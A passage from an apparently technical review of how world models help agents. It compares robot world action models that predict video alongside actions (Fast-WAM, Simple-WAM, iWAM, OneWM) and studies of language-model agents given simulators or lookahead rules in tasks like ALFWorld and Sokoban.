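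The researchers also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help with this prediction, presumably because the square had no effect on the reward and the agents had no reason to represent it. With a poor world model, neither method was consistently better at predicting this. The study covers one game and applied simulation only to the agents without an explicit planner, so differences between the methods partly reflect differences between the agents.

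Later work gives more reason to test a world model before using it to forecast behaviour. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduced five agents that learn from imagined experience and play Pong well. It then froze their world models and had a separately trained policy play inside them. The models often failed as simulators, and errors around the ball were one recurring problem. So an agent's high score doesn't show that its world model would predict what another policy, or a later version of the same one, would do.

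Some errors don't spoil a forecast, though. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026), a game of Pong lasting about 1,860 steps contained 15 inserted blackouts, and only two of them affected the final score. The agent made up for most of the others within a few paddle moves. A simulator with similarly brief faults might forecast the result of a game correctly while getting many individual moves wrong, so the accuracy it needs depends on what the observer wants to know.

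## Robot policies that predict video

World action models are robot policies that learn to predict video together with actions. Designers usually build them on a video generator already trained on a large amount of ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than recordings of robots. Generating video before every action is slow, so it matters in practice whether the policy needs the predicted video when it acts or only during training.

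### How a world action model is built

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built several versions of one model that differ in how the predicted video relates to the actions. Each version has a video expert, a pretrained generator with 5 billion parameters, and an action expert with about 1 billion, which produces 32 actions at a time. Both are transformers, and they process three groups of tokens: the current camera image, the future video frames and the actions.

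The future frames and the actions start as random noise, and the network turns them into a prediction by a method called flow matching. Let $y$ be the true future video (or the true actions) and $\epsilon$ a sample of noise. Training mixes the two,

$$y_\tau=(1-\tau)\,y+\tau\,\epsilon$$

and teaches the network to predict $\epsilon-y$ from the mixture, the current image and the written instruction. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise ($\tau=1$) and uses its own predictions to remove the noise in ten steps, until $\tau=0$. The total loss is the familiar weighted sum, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{vid}}$.

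The tokens exchange information through attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of features from other tokens. An attention mask sets some of these weights to zero. For token $i$, with query $q_i$ and with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ from the other tokens, the result is

$$\frac{\sum_j m_{ij}\,e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\;v_j}{\sum_j m_{ij}\,e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if token $i$ can read token $j$ and 0 if it can't. Setting $m_{ij}=0$ for every action token $i$ and future-video token $j$ closes the direct route from the predicted future to the actions. An indirect route would remain if the current-image tokens could read the future and the actions could then read those tokens. Fast-WAM closes this route too, because its current-image tokens read only one another.

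With both routes closed, deleting the future tokens can't change the actions, so Fast-WAM drops them when the robot acts and runs the video expert once, on the current image alone. The video loss still shapes the features that the actions depend on, because the future tokens attend to the current-image tokens during training and gradients flow back through them. Fast-WAM uses the same arrangement as Fang and Stachenfeld's small gridworld agent, but with 6 billion parameters.

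In the joint version, the network removes noise from the future video and the actions at the same time, and it can use each to refine the other. A third version generates the video first and then infers the actions from it.

### Fast-WAM's results without an imagined future

Yuan and colleagues tested the versions on RoboTwin, which has more than 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and LIBERO, which has 40 for a single arm. The table shows success rates in percent.

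| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no future at test time | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Joint video and actions | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Fast-WAM trained without the video loss | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Removing the video loss lowered scores by eight points on RoboTwin and four on LIBERO, while generating future video before acting changed them by about one point in either direction. When a real robot folded towels, the version trained without the video loss succeeded in 10% of attempts, far below the versions trained with it. Fast-WAM, which skips video generation when acting, took 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the version that generates video first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be valuable mainly because it improves the network's representations during training.

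Fast-WAM and the joint version have similar averages on RoboTwin but differ widely on some tasks. In ordinary scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of trials and the joint version in 3%. Fast-WAM hung up a mug in 58% of trials and the joint version in 71%. With 100 trials per task, the microwave gap is too large to be chance variation between trials. But the two versions were trained separately, so the gap could come from either access to the predicted future or ordinary variation between training runs.

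A more serious limitation is that these tests resembled the training data. Half the RoboTwin trials took place in scenes with randomised objects, backgrounds and lighting, but they were a weak test of generalization because the training data contained 25,000 demonstrations from randomised scenes and only 2,500 from ordinary ones.

### Testing outside the training conditions

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, followed Fast-WAM's recipe to train two models that differ only in the attention mask. In the first, the action tokens can attend to the future-video tokens, and the network denoises the video as it generates the actions. In the second, the action tokens can't attend to the future-video tokens, which are left out at test time. The table shows success rates in percent.

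| Test | With access to the future | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered conditions | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, no data on them | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| New tasks, video without action labels | 69.90 | 5.90 |

The first row reproduces Fast-WAM's result. The other rows show a difference between the versions that tests in familiar conditions had missed. Results on a real two-armed robot were similar. The two versions completed 87.0% and 87.6% of the steps in familiar conditions, but 68.3% and 25.2% after changes to the lighting, background or arrangement of objects.

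*iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with DROID, a varied collection of real robot recordings. It compared Fast-WAM with a policy that generates the future first, using the same video generator for both. On three simulated tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the other policy in 96.7%. On a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. Fast-WAM often handled objects unrelated to the instruction. When it had to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. The tests were small, with 20 trials per task on the real robot, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter much.

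#### Learning a task from video alone

The last row of Zhou and colleagues' table is the clearest case of predictive learning that doesn't carry over to a policy's actions. LIBERO consists of four groups of ten tasks. For each group in turn, the researchers trained the policy on demonstrations from the other three groups and used only videos from the held-out group. Those videos had no action labels, so they could be used to train the video expert but not the action expert.

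The videos raised success on the new tasks by 63.65 percentage points for the policy with access to the future and by 3.80 for the one without. The difference comes from the two steps Yu describes, predicting a future and then inferring the action that goes with it.

Videos of a new task can teach the policy the first step, predicting what the scene will look like as the robot carries out the task. The second step is choosing movements that bring about a given future scene. The policy can learn this from other tasks, because reaching for a bowl requires much the same arm movements whatever the robot does with it next. Together, the two steps can produce suitable actions for a task that the action expert was never trained on.

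The policy without access must map the current image and instruction directly to actions, and it has no examples of that mapping for the new task. Its video expert learned from the videos, and its action expert reads the video expert's features of the current image. But no action loss on the new tasks trained the action expert to use any new information in those features. Yu's proof that the two kinds of imitator are equivalent doesn't apply here because it assumes that both learn from the same demonstrations, including the actions.

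The transfer was far from complete. With access to the future, the policy succeeded on about 95% of new tasks in the groups that vary positions and objects, but on only 32% of new long tasks. In the same kind of test on RoboTwin, the success rate was 47.3% with access to the future and 4.8% without it.

### One pass over pure noise

A policy with access to the future runs the large video expert ten times for each set of actions. To test how many of these runs matter, Zhou and colleagues took a trained policy and stopped the video expert after fewer than ten runs. The action expert then kept using the features from the last run.

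Almost all the benefit came from the first run, even though the future tokens are pure noise during that run and contain no information about what will happen. On the LIBERO group that varies positions, one run raised success over the policy without access by 26.4 points under altered conditions and by 89.8 points on new tasks known from video. The other nine runs added at most 1.8 points in any test and slightly lowered success under altered conditions.

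The information comes from the network's attempt to remove the noise. When $\tau=1$, the noise is independent of the true future, so the output with the smallest expected squared error is

$$\epsilon-\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\mid o,\ell\,]$$

where $o$ is the current image and $\ell$ the instruction. To produce this output, the network has to work out the average future for this scene and this instruction. Features partway through that calculation can therefore be informative about the future even though no predicted frame exists yet. Fast-WAM has no future tokens when it acts, so it loses whatever the network would have computed in them, along with the video.

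The noise itself matters. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with learned vectors or with zeros and retrained the policy. Success on new tasks known from video fell from 97.2% to about 10%, and success under altered conditions fell from 87.5% to 59.8% with learned vectors and 65.3% with zeros. So giving the network extra tokens to compute with isn't enough. The video generator was originally trained to work on noise, which is probably why noise brings out what it learned.

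A policy that works this way falls somewhere between representation shaping and querying the model. Its actions depend on what the network computes internally about the future at decision time, but the network never completes a forecast. Watching the generated video is therefore a poor way to find out what guides the robot. If the later runs hardly matter, the video can become sharper or blurrier without much effect on the actions.

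Zhou and colleagues used the finding to build Simple-WAM, which runs the video expert once over pure noise and trains on pure noise half the time. It reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, above both earlier versions. It took 74.7 milliseconds to produce each set of actions, compared with 62.0 without access to the future and 286.9 with ten runs of the video expert. They suggest that changes to the camera image can corrupt a generated video but not pure noise. That is plausible, but Simple-WAM also trains on a different mixture of noise levels, which may account for part of its lead.

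*Faster-WAM* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar design. Its policy also makes a single pass over noise, and the action expert reads the video expert's features at only 8 of its 30 layers. The policy scored 73.57% on LIBERO-Plus, against 49.14% for Fast-WAM. The two policies differ in several ways, so this comparison, unlike Zhou and colleagues', doesn't isolate the effect of the future tokens.

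#### When the future doesn't match the action

An average future may not be enough when several different futures are likely. Suppose a robot could equally well reach for a cup on the left, at position $-1$, or one on the right, at position 1. The average is 0, where there is no cup. Full generation would produce a reach toward one of the cups, but a single pass might not.

Kapoor and colleagues found a related problem when they trained an action expert on features from one pass over random noise. On DROID, it fitted the recorded actions much worse than an action expert that saw the recorded future. Surprisingly, generating a complete future from the noise didn't help. The generated video might show the robot going left when the recorded robot went right.

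This gives a policy a good reason to ignore its predictions. Let $H$ be the history, $A$ the recorded action and $\hat Y$ a future generated from random noise. Once $H$ is known, $\hat Y$ carries no further information about which action the demonstrator took, so

$$p(A\mid H,\hat Y)=p(A\mid H)$$

The best the action expert can do in training is to disregard which future it received, however realistic that future looks.

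To avoid this, Kapoor and colleagues worked backwards from each recorded future to the noise that would have generated it, and trained the action expert on features from that noise. They also trained the video model to cover the whole path between noise and video in one step, so that a single pass points to a particular future. The resulting policy, iWAM, succeeded in 93.3% of trials on the unfamiliar DROID tasks, close to the 96.7% achieved by the policy that generates a full future.

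On LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, training on unmatched random noise worked as well as iWAM. Matching the noise probably matters more for varied data like DROID, where the same scene can lead to many behaviours. Zhou and colleagues' method may also avoid part of the problem. At noise levels below 1, its future tokens still contain traces of the recorded future, which the action expert can learn to use.

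### Corrupting and reversing the predicted future

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* compared training objectives and found that extra losses can lower performance. Comparing separately trained policies can't show whether a particular policy's actions depend on its predictions, so the paper also tested this directly by changing the predicted future inside two trained policies while leaving the current image unchanged. Both policies represent the future as two blocks of features, one for the earlier part and one for the later part.

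One intervention corrupted the content by mixing each block with noise, up to a strength of one half, while preserving the average and spread of each feature channel. Even at the maximum strength, the noise changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. The other intervention swapped the two blocks, so that the later part of the future came first. The table shows the effect of the swap at its strongest.

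| Test | Change in actions | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa-GR1, familiar conditions | 2.30–2.41% | 6.08–11.08 points |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered conditions | 12.79–14.36% | 24.24–32.37 points |

These policies' actions therefore depend on the predicted future. Changing the actions by about 2% can lower the success rate by up to 11 points, presumably because a small error while grasping is enough to cause failure and errors add up over a task.

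The paper concludes that policies rely on the temporal organisation of the future and not on its exact content. The claim about temporal organisation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. There are only two blocks, so reversing their order swaps them and gives the policy the wrong content for each moment. The policy might be using rough content, such as where the gripper will be first and next, which could survive considerable noise but not a swap. The swap may also change the features more than the noise does. A fairer comparison would use corruptions that change the features by the same amount.

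Either way, the result is consistent with the success of a single pass over noise. A policy that needs only a rough prediction of what comes next can work without a sharp video, but a predicted video that runs backwards would still give it the wrong order of events.

### Dependence and benefit

A policy can depend on its predictions and still do no better than a policy that never had any. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports results that distinguish dependence from improvement. Its policy predicts features of future video rather than frames, with one set for the near future and one for slightly later, and the action expert reads both. *PLaW-VLA* trains the policy first on video alone, then on a large collection of robot recordings, and finally on the target tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

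| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 97.40 | 72.70 |
| Full policy, predictions masked at test time | 93.05 | not tested |
| No access to predictions in the final stage | 96.85 | 69.81 |
| No prediction loss in the final stage | 96.30 | 67.56 |
| No video stage | 96.28 | 69.05 |
| No video stage and no world model | 96.05 | 65.49 |

The policy scored 93.05% with its predictions masked, three points below the 96.05% scored by the policy with no world model. These scores aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that losing a world model is worse than never having one. The policy without a world model also skipped the video stage, and it learned to act without predictions, whereas the masked policy lost them with no chance to adjust. The 96.05% should instead be compared with the 96.28% scored by the policy that skipped the video stage but kept its world model.

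The better comparison for masking is the policy that went through the same first two stages but had no access to predictions in the last one. It scored 96.85%. On LIBERO, this gives

$$\underbrace{97.40-93.05}_{\text{dependence}}=4.35\qquad\qquad\underbrace{97.40-96.85}_{\text{benefit}}=0.55$$

Dependence measures how much this particular policy relies on its predictions, while benefit measures how much better it performs than a policy trained without them. The difference between the two, 3.80 points, is roughly what the policy can recover by learning to act from the current image and the history instead of from its predictions.

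Even the small benefit on LIBERO is doubtful. The full policy's score varied between 96.47% and 97.40% late in its final training stage, so a half-point difference could come from the choice of when to stop training. The 2.89-point benefit on LIBERO-Plus is more convincing.

The 4.35-point drop may also overstate how much the policy depends on the content of the predictions. In 30% of training updates, the designers removed both the world model's predictions and its record of past images, to keep the policy from relying on them too heavily. Training never included the history without the predictions, so some of the drop may come from this unfamiliar combination. Replacing the predictions with ones from a different scene would better test whether their content matters.

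The drop also varied by type of task. Masking all predictions lowered success from 98.9% to 89.6% on the tasks that vary positions but left it at about 97% on the tasks that vary goals. On the goal tasks, masking only the more distant prediction gave 99.8% success, slightly better than the full policy.

Interventions on the predicted video show the same distinction more clearly. The table compares the two measures in percentage points. A policy's benefit is its lead over a separately trained partner whose action tokens have no access to the future frames.

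| Policy and test | Dependence | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| *PLaW-VLA*, LIBERO | 4.35 (masked) | 0.55 |
| *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, RoboCasa-GR1 | 6.08 to 11.08 (reversed) | −4.00 to −2.33 |
| *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, LIBERO-Plus | 24.24 to 32.37 (reversed) | 14.93 to 16.14 |

On RoboCasa-GR1, the policies clearly relied on the predicted future, and yet they did worse than partners that couldn't read it. An engineer who saw only the effect of reversing the future might conclude that prediction was essential to the robot's success, when removing the connection and retraining would have improved it. (Reversing a prediction supplies wrong information and masking supplies none, so the sizes in the middle column aren't comparable between the two papers.)

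### Benefit without dependence

Conversely, a robot policy can benefit from learning to predict without using its predictions, as agents such as MR.Q do. Fast-WAM gained from the video loss even though its actions can't depend on the predicted video. In *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the kind of prediction matters and whether learning to act also improves prediction.

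In their model, OneWM, the predicted video can read the actions, but the action tokens can read only the current image and earlier actions. Each training example takes one of three forms:

- All the actions are noisy. The network learns to generate them and to predict the video.
- The first few actions are the true ones and the rest are noisy.
- All the actions are the true ones, and the network only has to predict what they lead to.

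By default, these make up 60%, 25% and 15% of the examples. Su and colleagues compared OneWM with two policies of the same design that always train on noisy actions. In one of them, the video prediction has no access to the actions. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Test | Video can't read actions | Video reads noisy actions | OneWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 92.45 | 92.60 | 94.95 |
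| LIBERO-Plus | 53.37 | 52.50 | 59.27 |
| RoboCasa365 (household tasks) | 28.32 | not tested | 36.68 |

All three policies learn to predict video, so the gain seems to come from learning the effects of particular actions. This learning must help through the shared features or the training of the action expert, since the predicted frames cannot affect the actions. On LIBERO-Plus, success improved most with noisy camera images, rising from about 50% to 67%. Under changed lighting, OneWM did slightly worse than the other two policies.

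The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of predicting consequences. When OneWM is given the true first few actions, it is also trained to complete a partly known sequence of actions, unlike the other policies. This training alone could improve the action expert. Testing a version with partly known actions that the video prediction couldn't use would separate the two effects.

Su and colleagues also tested whether learning to predict actions improves video prediction, by comparing OneWM with a model that learned only to predict video from true actions. OneWM's predictions were slightly closer to the real video on all three benchmarks, with a gain of about half a decibel on a standard measure of image accuracy. One measure of overall realism got a little worse on LIBERO. They note that the video quality of Cosmos 3, another model of video and actions, had declined slightly when it also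 learned to predict actions, so learning both tasks together doesn't always improve both.

Changing the balance between the three forms of training can make the policy much worse without noticeably affecting its video quality. When only 30% of the examples had all actions noisy, OneWM still predicted video about as well, but its success rate fell to 87.8% on LIBERO and 38.0% on LIBERO-Plus. The robot always starts from noisy actions when it acts, and this version had less training on that.

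### Why the studies disagree

Fast-WAM and the later studies disagree mostly because they tested under different conditions. Mapping images directly to actions works well enough when the robot has plenty of demonstrations and faces scenes and tasks like those it trained on. The predicted future helps when demonstrations are scarce, the scene has changed or the task is known only from video. Zhou and colleagues reproduced both results with the same recipe, which makes this explanation fairly secure. Even on RoboTwin, where Fast-WAM had done well, its success rate was only 4.8% with 10 demonstrations per task, compared with 35.0% for the policy with access to the predicted future.

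Their conclusion that policies need to model the future at test time is harder to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, who had found that erasing information about the future from Fast-WAM's features had little effect on its actions. Wang and colleagues' own policy, RelayWAM, has no future tokens at test time. It adds a small set of layers that collect information from the video expert's features of the current image and pass it to the action tokens. RelayWAM scored 72.03% on LIBERO-Plus, higher than Zhou and colleagues' policy with ten runs of the video expert.

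With these extra layers, adding the video loss raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 15.6 points, compared with 5.2 points in the basic design. Erasing information about the future changed RelayWAM's actions markedly, but in Fast-WAM it had about as much effect as erasing an equal number of random directions. So a policy may not need future tokens if predictive information can effectively influence its actions in some other way. However, the extra layers run at decision time, and may do some of the computation about the future that future tokens do in other designs.

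The size of the benefit under altered conditions varies too. Access to the future raised scores on LIBERO-Plus by 14 to 16 points in two of the studies but by only about 3 in *PLaW-VLA*. One likely reason is that *PLaW-VLA* starts from $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy already trained on a large amount of robot data, while the Fast-WAM designs start from a video generator that was not. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus without predicting any video, more than Simple-WAM. Broad training on robot data may thus provide much of the robustness that other policies get from prediction. That training didn't help $\pi_{0.5}$ with the new tasks, where the policy succeeded in 9.4% of trials and had no way to learn from the unlabelled videos.

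Some of the variation probably comes from differences in training and testing. Four groups report similar scores for Fast-WAM on LIBERO-Plus, between 49% and 54%. But Wang and colleagues list 59.1% for the joint version and Zhou and colleagues list 67.7%, so the predicted future appears to add about 8 points in one paper and 14 in the other. Zhou and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold for larger video models or for ones first trained on robot data.

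## Language-model agents offered a simulator

When a world model is an optional tool, as in the January 2026 study by Qian and colleagues, an agent may ignore it or use it badly. In the study's four interactive tasks, the simulator was a copy of the real environment in its current state, so inaccurate predictions couldn't explain a poor result.

The interactive tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, walking to a target in a 3D building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The other tasks were four sets of questions about pictures, with the video generator Wan2.1 as the simulator. Nine vision-language models worked under three conditions. The prompt either didn't mention the simulator, offered it as an option, or told the agent to simulate its actions before carrying them out. The table gives percentages for the interactive tasks.

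| Model | Episodes with a call, when optional | Success, hidden | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 27 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1 | 41 | 43 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 20.8 | 47 | 48 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1 | 42 | 38 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2 | 40 | 34 | 24 |
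| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1 | 37 | 33 | 24 |

Average success across the nine models fell from 37% to 33% when the simulator was optional and to 22% when it was required. The Llama models called the simulator most often and gained nothing from it. Within each GPT generation, the smaller model called it more often than the larger one, but among the Qwen models, the smallest called it least.

The very low usage rates come from the question-answering sets, where five of the nine models called the simulator on fewer than 1% of questions and GPT-5 never called it. Optional access changed no model's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. This result is weaker evidence about the agents because the generated images sometimes contained errors.

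### Turns spent simulating

Success rates fell under compulsory use partly because simulated turns count towards the 15-turn limit on each episode. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it used an average of 12.3 of its 14.4 turns per episode on simulator calls, which left about two for acting in the real environment. Having so few turns would lower any agent's success rate. GPT-5 made only 4.4 calls, and its success rate fell much less. Episodes with more calls also succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues take repeated calls as a sign of unresolved confusion, but lost turns and harder problems would produce the same correlation.

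Individual episodes are also noisy evidence of whether the simulator helped. On one question set, 13% of GPT-5's answers changed between right and wrong when it had access to the simulator, although it never called the simulator. Those changes must come from ordinary variation or the different prompt. Llama 4 Maverick's eight-point fall on the interactive tasks is harder to dismiss, because the model called the simulator in nearly every episode and many more episodes changed from success to failure than the reverse.

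### When to simulate, what the result means, and what to do next

To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues read 60 cases in which the outcome differed with and without the simulator, and categorized the reasons. GPT-4o then applied these categories to the remaining cases by comparing the two runs in each. On the 60 cases, the main reason GPT-4o chose matched the human choice 82% of the time. Some of these explanations may describe random variation between runs, because outcomes often changed even when the agent never called the simulator.

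The paper groups the failures by stage. An agent may simulate when it doesn't need to, or fail to simulate when it should. It may misread the result, especially in question answering, where a vague request produced an ambiguous picture that misled the agent. Or it may read the result correctly but not act on it. This last failure was typical of the interactive tasks, where agents got stuck in loops and kept revising their plans without making progress.

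Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. If the guess was wrong, a plausible-looking simulation could make the agent more confident in that guess. Qian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having the agent propose several possibilities, simulate each one and compare the results.

The prompt may have contributed to the low usage. In the frozen-lake task, it described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", although the simulator was a copy of the environment. This warning gave agents some reason to rely on their own judgment.

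### Newer models

All nine models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and none are Claude or Gemini models. Newer agents use simulators in some settings. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) gave agents a program that simulates the chemistry of water solutions. Five Claude and GPT models, including GPT-5.4, gained 15 to 41.5 percentage points over their best results without it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost 17 points, largely because it often failed to produce any answer.

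In *SimuVerity* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 builds engineering models in the program Simulink. On ten tasks, its score fell from 78.5 to 7.9 when it could no longer run simulations. *SimuVerity* chose tasks on which the agent had done well with all its tools, so its score had little room to rise, but the drop was so large that the agent almost certainly relied on the simulation feedback.

These simulators give the agent something it clearly needs, such as the result of a long calculation or a test of what it is building. A preview of the next move in Sokoban may help less, because the agent can often predict the result of one move itself and the preview doesn't show whether the puzzle has become unsolvable. So the newer results don't show that a newer model would do better on Qian and colleagues' tasks.

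Agents can also leave tools other than simulators unused. The coding agent in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) had a working tool for looking up stored advice but did not call it in any test run.

An agent that doesn't ask for forecasts can be shown them anyway. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose an action, showed it a forecast from a separately trained model, and let it reconsider. With forecasts of the next observation, Claude revised 20% of its actions in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, and its success rate rose only from 54.6% to 58.5%. Forecasts reaching to the next subgoal raised the rate to 66.7%, although Claude revised slightly fewer actions.

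Most of the forecasts that changed the agent's decisions predicted a failure. The researchers therefore trained a model to issue a warning only when it predicts a failure, partly by rewarding it when the agent succeeded. With these warnings, the agent's success rate reached 78.9%. The warnings include advice on how to avoid the failure as well as the prediction.

Training can also teach an agent when to look ahead. Reinforcement learning led the agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) to plan with predicted images mainly after a failure and to compare alternative futures at critical decisions.

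### Choosing the action with the best predicted consequence

The agent can also follow a fixed rule that leaves it no choice about whether to simulate. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested such a rule in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. At every step:

1. The policy samples four actions.
2. A world model predicts the text of the next observation for each distinct action.
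3. A critic reads the history with the action and the predicted observation added, and estimates the chance of eventually completing the task.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest estimate.

The only reward is 1 for completing the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of a state is then simply the probability of success from there. The critic learned to estimate this from the policy's own successes and failures. If $\hat s(a)$ is the predicted situation after action $a$ and $V$ the critic's estimate, the rule picks

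$$\hat a=\arg\max_a V\big(\hat s(a)\big)$$

This scores an action by what it achieves, even if the text barely changes. Heating a mug may produce only a brief confirmation, but a task that requires a hot mug can't succeed without that action.

The policy, the critic and the world model are separate adapters, small sets of trained weights added to the same frozen 4-billion-parameter language model. Training the world model's adapter therefore can't change the policy's features, and the policy stayed fixed during this test, so representation shaping can't explain the result.

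| How the agent chose among the four actions | Success |
|---|---|
| The most frequent one | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predictions from the untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with true next observations | 70.4% |

Predicted consequences raised success by 9.5 points over majority vote, close to the 13.5-point gain from true ones. The remaining gap may come from the list of available actions rather than from errors in the predicted text. A true next state includes an updated list, which the world model doesn't predict. When Gao and colleagues combined the true observation with the old list, success was 65.3%, about the same as with predictions.

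The world model predicted the next observation exactly in 99.7% of cases where earlier observations determined it, but in only 26% of cases where an action revealed new objects. Given pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, the critic ranked 57% correctly, barely better than guessing. In the quarter of pairs where its two estimates were furthest apart, it ranked 71% correctly. A rule can apparently gain a lot from a weak critic if the critic is right about the few choices that decide the task.

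Lookahead added less once the policy had improved. Gao and colleagues applied the same rule to policies from ordinary PPO training. It raised the success rate by 5.0 percentage points when the policy alone succeeded 68.9% of the time, and by 2.7 points after further training had raised the policy's own success rate to 89.8%.

### Training the policy on the comparisons

The policy can learn from these comparisons and then act without the world model. In a first test, Gao and colleagues trained the policy on the critic's preferred actions, with no task reward. After one round of training, the policy's success rate without the world model rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training on majority-vote labels instead gave 56.9%.

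The full method, WM-PPO, adds the comparisons to PPO during training. The agent still carries out the first of its four sampled actions, so the comparisons don't affect its choice at that step. Afterwards, training makes the preferred action more likely and the others less likely. If the preferred action appears once among the four samples, it receives an extra training signal of $+\tfrac34 w$, and each of the others receives $-\tfrac14 w$. The average of the four estimates serves as an additional target for the critic.

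The weight $w$ keeps unreliable comparisons from doing damage. For each training task, the agent plays one full episode and then three more, each of which returns to a random point in the first and usually tries a different action there. This shows whether the action the critic preferred really led to a better outcome. Let $g$ be the average advantage of the preferred action over $n$ such tests with a similar gap between the critic's estimates. With at least 20 tests, the weight is

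$$w=\frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With 60 tests and an average advantage of 0.04, for example, $w$ is 0.48. In a single run without this weighting, success on ScienceWorld eventually grew no faster than with plain PPO.

The table shows the success rates of policies acting alone, in percent. All but the second row used roughly similar amounts of real interaction.

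| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO with more interaction | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| Same branching episodes, no comparisons | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| Comparisons, actions scored without predicted observations | 84.4 | 46.1 |
| Comparisons, actions scored by predicted observations | 88.4 | 47.2 |
| Full WM-PPO, with the extra critic target | 87.5 | 52.9 |

Comparing untried actions clearly helped, adding about 10 points on ALFWorld and 6 on ScienceWorld relative to the same branching episodes without comparisons. The comparisons may not have to go through a predicted observation, because a network that scored each action directly did nearly as well. The differences of 4 and 1 points are small given how much that network's results varied between runs. PaW, which trains the policy itself to predict observations, came close to WM-PPO on ALFWorld with 85.4% but reached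 only 35.6% on ScienceWorld, with one run on each.

On ALFWorld, WM-PPO's advantage was mostly in learning speed. After about 50% more training, PPO had reached 85.0% and WM-PPO 88.7%. WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours per round of training as PPO, so it makes most sense where real interaction is slow or expensive.

Once trained, the policy never queries the world model, as in DreamerV3.

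### What differs besides the rule

Qian and colleagues' agents had an accurate simulator and mostly left it idle or used it badly, while Gao and colleagues' agent gained from a less accurate one. The explicit rule is an obvious difference, since it settles when to simulate and what to do with the result. But several other things differ too:

- Gao and colleagues' critic had learned from the policy's own results how promising a situation was. Qian and colleagues' agents had to judge this without such training.
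- The policy had already trained on the household tasks, whereas the other agents used general-purpose models as they were.
- Simulating used up none of the agent's 40 steps, and the predictions never entered the policy's record of events, so they couldn't confuse it later.
- The tasks used text instead of images.

Two later studies separate some of these factors by applying a rule without a trained critic. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) had a language model rate four possible actions in ALFWorld after reading a note about each one's outcome. With true outcomes, Qwen3.8-27B chose the best action in 93.8% of cases, up from 85.3% without notes. When the notes reported successful actions as failures and failed actions as successes, the figure fell to 77.8%. The stated outcomes therefore affected the model's choices, even though it had no special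 training in judging them.

The model's own predictions made no difference to these single decisions. Over whole games, however, they raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as true outcomes did. Notes that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier raised it to 87.3%, so much of the gain seems to come from reminding the agent of what it already knew.

The rule can also lower performance. Gemma-4-31B succeeded in 77.6% of games when it simply acted, and in 70.9% when it rated its options without notes. Adding true outcomes brought it back to 77.6%, so the exact simulator and the rule for using it together gave no net gain.

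Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, found that agents operating desktop software with a tutorial gained almost nothing from seeing the true outcomes of possible actions. The agent proposed three actions, and the same model, acting as a judge, picked one. With Qwen3.8-27B, the success rate was 71.0% without lookahead and between 70.1% and 72.3% when the judge saw real screenshots of what would follow. Lookahead did help an earlier model when there was no tutorial, so the tutorial probably supplied much of the same information. The judge also often failed to recognise progress or a completed task in the screenshots. A critic trained on successes and failures might recognise these better.

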